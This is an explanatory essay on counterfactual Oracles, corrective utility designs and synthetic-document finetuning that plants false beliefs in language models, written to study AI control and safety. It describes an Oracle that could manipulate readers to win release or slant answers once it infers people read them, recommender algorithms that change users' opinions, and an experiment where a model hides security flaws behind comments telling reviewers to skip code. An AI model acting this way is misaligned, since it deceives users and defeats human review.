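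Another commenter proposed a version with a single digit, which is almost certainly 1 but which noise could turn into 0. If the digit is 0, the agent has its ordinary utility. If it is 1, the agent gets its ordinary utility plus a correction:

Correction = average utility had the digit been 0 − average utility given that it is 1

Both averages take the agent's earlier actions as given. Suppose that one action is worth 10 if the digit is 0 and nothing if it is 1, and another is worth 4 if the digit is 0 and 8 if it is 1. An ordinary agent that expects a 1 with probability 0.99 takes the second action, which is worth 7.96 on average. With the correction, the first action is worth 10 on average and the second 4, whichever digit arrives, so the agent takes the first, as if it were certain of a 0. After a 1 arrives, the correction is a fixed sum that no later action can change, so the agent goes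 back to pursuing its ordinary utility in the actual world, without ever having to suppose that an astronomical coincidence took place.

Armstrong replied that this seemed to work, and that he wasn't sure which approach was better. The single digit seems preferable when the agent has to keep acting after the signal arrives. But it gives the agent no reason to keep the correction in place. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that, with similar corrective rewards, an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction.

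A third objection is that the agent ignores harm in worlds where its utility is constant. A commenter imagined a device that slightly raises the agent's utility if the noise strikes and destroys the Earth if it doesn't. Somebody who thought the noise very likely might still leave the device alone, because they could be wrong. The agent with the altered utility uses it, because its utility is the same whatever happens if the noise doesn't strike. The objection is correct, and the problem follows from the same cancellation that makes the design work. It is most serious for agents that can act freely in the world. An Oracle can only write an answer, and it has no reason to either avoid or seek one that would do harm if someone read it.

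The discussion also showed that the agent's behavior depends heavily on which event is chosen. One suggestion was to put explosives inside an AI and have it care only about worlds in which they never go off. Such an agent would try hard to stop anyone from pressing the detonator button, because pressing it could take the world out of the set it cares about. Armstrong replied that the agent should instead care only about worlds in which one particular wire in the detonator fails to carry the signal. The button does nothing in those worlds, so the agent has no need to stop anyone from pressing it.

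### Erasures that really happen

The noise on Armstrong's wire would probably never occur in practice. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) replaced it with an erasure that occasionally happens, and called the result a counterfactual Oracle. They assume the worst case, in which the system is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it.

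Somebody asks the Oracle for the future value of a quantity F, such as a share price in three months' time, and it gives an answer o. Usually the Oracle then shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the answer. Occasionally an erasure hides the answer from everybody. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the Oracle for accuracy, for example with −(F − o)². If F has mean m and variance v when an erasure occurs, then

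Expected reward = P(erasure) × (−(m − o)² − v)

Nobody reads an erased answer, so m and v don't depend on o, and the best answer is o = m, the average value of F in a world where nobody sees the answer. The probability of an erasure only multiplies the total, as P(N) does in the case of the wire. The Oracle gains nothing by manipulating people, because whenever they can read its answer, it has already shut down without a reward. This holds only if the automatic system can't be manipulated, and a critic in the discussion of *problems with counterfactual oracles* objected that the design moves the difficulty to that system without solving it.

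Real erasures deprive users of some answers but give the Oracle data to learn from. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an Oracle whose erasures occur only in its planning model, where people always see a blank screen. Its learning system must predict how people react to blank screens without any examples in its records. The paper suggests using past occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would have been as uninformative as a blank screen. Real random erasures provide direct evidence. Erasing one answer in a hundred would yield about a hundred scored answers from ten thousand questions.

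The timing of the erasure also matters. A participant in the same discussion pointed to an argument by Paul Christiano about a similar scheme, in which the system answers first and a random choice then determines whether the answer is used as training data. As long as the system can't predict that choice, the training cases can't differ noticeably from the others before it is made. Randomising in this way therefore meets Armstrong's condition on earlier events.

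The world in which the Oracle's answer is erased must also be one the users want to know about. If they respond to an erasure by asking a second Oracle, the first will predict a world in which people read the second one's answer, so Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking again. *Conditioning Predictive Models* goes further and concludes that a predictor should probably suppose a world with no powerful AIs. But removing more from the supposed world makes it less like the users' own. A commenter on *an oracle standard trick* similarly argued that when businesses rely on an Oracle, the more useful its forecasts have been, the more its sudden silence would disrupt the market it predicts.

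Other commenters saw a danger in long forecasts. If a hostile AI came into existence in the erased world before the question's deadline, it could plant a manipulative text where the Oracle's prediction would cover it. The Oracle would then accurately reproduce the text for readers in the world without an erasure. With overlapping questions, such a message could pass backwards from one Oracle to another over decades. Their precaution was to stop using Oracles until the erased question's deadline had passed.

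*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses a related method, in which people ask a predictive AI for the probability of an event on the assumption that the AI's output has no influence, for instance because somebody deletes it immediately. If that assumption contradicts the data the AI learned from, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer may look valid. Actually deleting outputs prevents this by giving the assumed deletion a positive probability.

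### A right answer about a different world

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. With a published forecast, each company made 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error fell to zero in those but not in the published episodes. For example, a company that would have made 6 with no forecast makes 7.8 when the network publishes a forecast of 6. With perfect counterfactual forecasts, the mean squared error for published answers works out at about 19.

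Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, regards this gap as a basic fault in counterfactual questions. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the assumption "nobody reads this" is false, so the answer describes the wrong world when people's reactions matter. The obvious alternative is a forecast that stays true after publication, which for this company is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But many questions have several such forecasts, and an Oracle that picks one is choosing what will happen. Heitzig proposes that the Oracle instead report the smallest set of values that remains correct whichever part of it people act on. If people react to some value within the range they read, the company's set is the interval from 6 to 10.5.

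The criticism is fair when people want to know what will actually happen, but it has less force when they want to prevent something. Suppose a town will flood with probability 0.9 if nobody acts, and with probability 0.05 if the council reads a figure of 0.9 and builds a wall. If the council acts on high figures and ignores low ones, no single figure stays true after publication. The counterfactual Oracle answers 0.9, which is what the council needs to know to decide whether to build the wall. If the council also builds the wall when it sees both figures, Heitzig's rule gives the set {0.05, 0.9}. His sets always include the probability that would hold if no answer were given, but they don't mark which value it is.

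## Planted beliefs and changed goals, in argument and experiment

The Kennedy denier and the agent with the noisy wire both act on something false. The denier does so because of a false belief, while having ordinary goals. The agent with the wire has accurate beliefs, but its designers have changed which outcomes it cares about. Armstrong insisted on this difference in the comments on *JFK was not assassinated*. When a commenter, gjm, doubted that the difference matters if the agent behaves the same way in either case, Armstrong replied with an example involving a coin.

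### Two ways to overrate heads

One way to make an agent treat the next toss of a fair coin as if heads had a probability of 2/3 is to give it a false belief about the coin. For example, it could start with a probability of 1/3 that the coin is weighted and always lands heads, and 2/3 that the coin is fair. Its probability for heads is then 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

But the agent can examine the coin. If a fair coin is ten times as likely as a weighted one to pass a balance test, each pass divides the odds on the weighted coin by ten. The table shows the agent's probability of heads with this prior and two stronger ones.

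| Balance tests passed | Starts at 2/3 | Starts at 0.999 | Starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.524 | 0.990 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.502 | 0.917 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 1 |

The other way is to leave the agent's probability at 1/2 and double its reward whenever the coin lands heads. Offer it a bet that wins £1 on heads and loses £x on tails:

Value of the bet = 1/2 × 2 × 1 − 1/2 × x

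The agent accepts if x is below 2, as would an agent with ordinary rewards that believed heads had a probability of 2/3. Balance tests only confirm that the coin is fair, so the agent with doubled rewards keeps betting this way however much it learns about coins. Multiplying its reward by 999 instead would make it permanently act as if heads had a probability of 0.999.

Only the last of the planted priors is equally permanent. An agent with that prior behaves like one whose reward is constant whenever the coin lands tails: both act as if heads were certain. Armstrong concluded that changing the reward has the same effect as changing the prior only when designers set either the probability or the utility of one outcome to zero.

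That is slightly too strong. An agent's choices depend on how much weight each history carries:

Weight of h = P(h) × P(data | h) × m(h)

Here m(h) is the factor by which designers have multiplied either the prior or the reward, and the product is the same in both cases. If they doubled the prior of every complete history in which this particular toss lands heads, the agent would still expect heads with probability 2/3, even after accepting from balance tests that the coin is perfectly balanced. That would be an odd belief, because a planted belief usually comes with a reason that evidence can refute, such as a weighted coin. Armstrong's claim holds for beliefs that come with such a reason.

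Doubling the reward also has little effect once the agent has seen the coin land. Suppose it shows tails, and the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it misread the coin. Doubling the reward for heads makes the agent act as if that chance were two in a billion, and multiplying the reward by 999 raises it only to about one in a million. If the reward on tails is the same whatever the agent does, the agent acts as if it had certainly misread the coin. Kennedy's death has also already happened, and many people witnessed it, so designers need the extreme version of either method to make an agent act as if it never happened.

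### Reasoning round the belief

The exchange about the coin was part of a longer argument begun by a commenter called V_V, who wrote, "You can't obtain reliable control by planting false beliefs in your agent". V_V argued that a clever Oracle would realise that anyone who builds an Oracle wants to read its answers, and might even infer that its builders had planted a false belief in it. It would then be in the denier's position, and after enough reflection it would hold the belief formally but act as if it were false.

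Armstrong replied that he was not planting beliefs, and that knowing how it was built would not affect the Oracle as long as the probability of erasure stayed the same. V_V then argued that the Oracle could assume the noise destroyed its message and still expect people to read it. For example, they might be able to read the Oracle's mind or see the message before it entered the wire.

The commenter gjm put this in general terms. Let X be the claim that noise destroyed the message, and Y the claim that people can read it anyway by some unknown route. Let Z be an action the designers don't want, such as slanting the answer to influence its readers. If believing X would lead the agent to infer Y and do Z, then an agent that acts exactly as if it believed X will also do Z, whatever it really believes.

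Armstrong's answer was that the agent won't act on Y until it sees evidence that somebody has read the message. Suppose, for example, that Y has a probability of one in a million given X, and that by slanting its answer the agent loses 1 unit of utility if nobody reads the message and gains G units if somebody does. Slanting is worthwhile only if G is more than about a million. Now suppose the agent sees people acting on its message, which would happen by coincidence only one time in a billion if the message had been lost. The odds on Y given X rise to a thousand to one, and the agent starts slanting its answers. Armstrong accepted this result. By then the agent knows that X is almost certainly false, but it still acts on the remote chance that X and Y are both true, because nothing else affects its utility.

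Armstrong wrote that he saw no remaining disagreement and only wanted to stress that the agent behaves as intended until it observes such evidence. This may be enough for an Oracle, because its operators can switch it off before then.

V_V's objection still holds in one respect, because the probability of Y has to be low from the start. If the operators keep an ordinary log of everything the Oracle writes, Y might have a probability of one half even when the noise destroys the signal, and the Oracle would then benefit from slanting its answer for any G above 1. The erasure therefore has to destroy every copy that people could read.

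### Trying to make the past come true

In a last comment, gjm raised a different problem, and Armstrong did not reply to it in the thread. An agent whose utility is constant in every world where somebody assassinated Kennedy may be extremely keen to influence whether that happened if it sees even a tiny chance of doing so, like the agent that heats the gas to make the noise more likely.

The size of that chance can be worked out in an example. Let the constant be zero, and suppose the evidence has reduced the probability that nobody assassinated Kennedy to p. If nobody did, the agent can earn 10 units by getting on with its work. Searching for a way to change the past would cost 1 of those units and would succeed with probability q:

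Value of ordinary work = p × 10

Value of searching = (p + q) × 9

Searching is better if q is greater than p/9. If p is one in a trillion, q only has to exceed one in nine trillion. Stronger evidence for the assassination lowers this threshold, so a better-informed agent may have more reason to search.

The denier doesn't have this problem, since it is already certain that nobody assassinated Kennedy and sees nothing to change. So even at zero, the two methods give the same behaviour only if the agent believes it cannot influence the event. Past events seem the safest choice here, and gjm agreed that changing one would need "weird physics". But an agent that gives every physical theory some probability might not put q below p/9 when p is one in a trillion.

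### Another variable with the same information

The denier can forecast normally because it can infer from the films and witnesses everything about the future that it would have inferred from the assassination. Armstrong and Gorman later found that a similar substitution can make a method for preventing manipulation fail. Carey and colleagues had proposed the method for algorithms that choose which posts to show people, because such an algorithm can get more clicks by changing its users' opinions. In their design, the algorithm chooses posts by predicting what users would have clicked on if their opinions had stayed the same. It therefore plans around a partly false past, in which users saw the posts but their opinions never changed.

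One commenter gave an example in which this works. An algorithm suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click each cat post with probability 0.5. They click the first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click every later one. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average and five cat posts get 0.97, so an ordinary algorithm shows pandas. An algorithm that has to assume the user's opinion of pandas never changes predicts only 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it shows cats.

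Armstrong and Gorman's example is the mobile game with the flashy mace, in which an algorithm chooses a new player's first opponent to increase the player's spending on weapons. In the first version, the choice is between two equally skilled opponents, one with a plain longsword and one with a flashy sword. The player knows the swords are equally good, but losing to the flashy one makes the player overrate it. If the longsword costs £5 and the flashy sword £20, an ordinary algorithm picks the opponent with the flashy sword. Under the design, the algorithm must calculate as if the player still ranks the swords equally, so it predicts the sale of a £5 longsword in either case and has no basis for preferring one opponent.

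In the second version, the expensive weapon is a mace. Watching an opponent use a weapon also teaches the player how to use it, and the skills for swords and maces differ. The algorithm's records then contain only the first two rows of this table, but the design makes it predict the third:

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Player's ranking | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Equal | £5 |
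| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | £20 |
| Mace | Mace | Equal | Never observed |

Two rules fit the records perfectly. If players buy the weapon they rank highest, or the cheaper one in a tie, the sale in the third row should be £5 and the design works. If players buy the weapon they have learned to use, the sale should be £20, and the algorithm will keep choosing the opponent with the mace, as it did before its design was changed. A blend of the two rules that gives skill a weight of w predicts a sale of 5 + 15 × w pounds, so any weight above zero still favours the mace.

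The design removes the player's changed opinion from the calculation but leaves the player's new skill, and in these records the opinion can be inferred from the skill. Armstrong and Gorman argue that shared information of this kind will generally undermine the method, because choices that used to manipulate players will still be associated with high predicted sales. More data helps only if some players learn to use the mace without coming to prefer it, and such players may be unusual. One solution they mention is to use a random future event instead, which carries no information about the present. Armstrong's noisy wire relies on such an event.

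Carey and colleagues welcomed the criticism and agreed that an agent with no incentive to control a variable may still influence it as a side effect. They said their analysis identifies whether controlling the variable would serve the agent as a means to its goal, and they renamed the concept an "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger is greater than a side effect, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Carey and colleagues replied that there might be subtleties there.

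The commenter with the panda example suggested holding the player's skill fixed as well. That would deal with the mace, but any other variable that reveals the player's opinion would also have to be held fixed, and each one makes the algorithm worse at predicting sales. The commenter noted that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to achieve the same thing.

### Training a false event into a language model

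The 2016 argument was about imaginary agents. Since then, researchers have planted false beliefs about events in language models, which are programs trained to predict text. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) started with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true. They had a language model write about 40,000 documents set in that world, then trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on them as if they were ordinary text.

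Several of the claims resemble Armstrong's example. In one, Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, survives the attack that killed him in December 2024. In another, the airliner that crashed at Muan in South Korea that month lands safely. The model's original training data ended before these events, so it had not learned what really happened. Other claims contradicted its earlier training, such as a report that a Delaware judge had upheld Elon Musk's pay package, which she had actually struck down. The most extreme claims, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, contradicted basic knowledge.

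Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with that claim in a wide range of contexts. By this definition, gjm's agent, which acts exactly as if it believed X, does believe X. The trained models generally gave the false version in multiple-choice and open-ended answers. In the hardest test, the model had to reason about which of two accounts, one true and one false, was more likely. Scores on this test fell steadily as the false claims became less plausible. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems but rejected it when shown the true law alongside it.

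The results for Thompson and the airliner call for some caution. The researchers chose surprising news, so even the untrained model often found the false version more plausible. The untrained model also declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions about events, compared with about a fifth for the trained model, and the scores exclude these refusals.

In a further experiment, a prompt told the model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. The claim trained into the model was that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it. In the side-by-side test, the model nearly always recognised this claim as false, yet it sometimes put such comments above its hidden flaws. V_V had expected the reverse, that an agent would formally hold a planted belief but act as if it were false. Stating the claim in the prompt had the same effect, so the training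 was not essential.

### Direct answers and inferences

A model could repeat a false claim without drawing any conclusions from it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested for this by planting 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and compared this method with two others: stating the claim in a prompt and directly editing the model's internal connections.

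One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write a recipe page or software for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. None of these prompts mentioned the claim. Models trained on the documents usually answered in line with the planted claim, unless it was among the most implausible. Models that had the claim in their prompt did too, but directly edited models mostly did not. Another language model judged the answers, and the researchers discarded those that didn't clearly fit either the false claim or the true one.

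Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but did much worse on questions that required inferring consequences. Direct questions alone would not have revealed the difference.

Models also brought up some planted claims where they were irrelevant. One model was trained to believe that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had succeeded in trials and won unanimous approval. It then mentioned the drug when somebody asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesman. Armstrong wanted a supposition that changes as little else as possible, but this one affected the answer to an unrelated question. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced the problem. So did starting each synthetic document with a special tag, which taught the model to bring up the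 claim mainly after the tag.

As with the denier's explanations, claims that started out more probable were easier to plant. On most measures, the probability that the model gave to the false answer before this training accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in how well the training worked. The training typically began to work after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though the least plausible claims needed more.

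### Under challenge

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the models would keep the planted claims when challenged. In one test, the models were told they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Models with the claim in their prompt often gave it up. Those trained on documents mostly kept it, and some defended it with details from the invented world. The least plausible claims were again the least robust. Extra time to reason made little difference. A version of Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, switched positions while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

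V_V thought an agent might work out that its builders had planted a belief. To test whether knowing about the method would help a model resist it, the researchers first trained one on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing the method, then planted the claims in the usual way. The model accepted them as readily as before. Even a warning at the top of every document that its contents were false weakened the model's belief in only the most implausible claims. When the researchers instead trained the model on conversations with instructions to pretend that a claim was true, it stopped using the claim once the instructions were gone. Pretending can therefore differ from believing in these systems, even when both produce the same direct answers.

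The researchers also used probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by a model's internal activity. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most of the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to pick out the false ones. The probes identified most of the false claims but missed every false event dated after the model's original training and three of the five dated shortly before it ended. Even where a probe succeeded, it may have detected a quirk of the synthetic documents, such as their frequent use of words for surprise.

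Under these tests, belief in a planted event resembles an ordinary false belief more than a decoupled one, because it changes the model's inferences as well as its statements. This is expected when the documents describe a whole world in which the claim is true. A model that learns Thompson survived also learns what followed from his survival, and no merging event brings that world back in line with the real one.

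The denier's forecasts recovered only after it had seen a great deal of contrary evidence. Wang and colleagues put the true account in a model's prompt, which reversed its multiple-choice answers but lowered its scores on open-ended and side-by-side questions much less. They did not thoroughly test the effect of continued contrary information, and they warn that a model regularly exposed to outside information might gradually correct its false beliefs. Such a model would be decoupled in Armstrong's sense if it still maintained that Thompson survived but correctly predicted the news from a murder trial. It might instead accept that he died, because the training does not fix any probability at zero.
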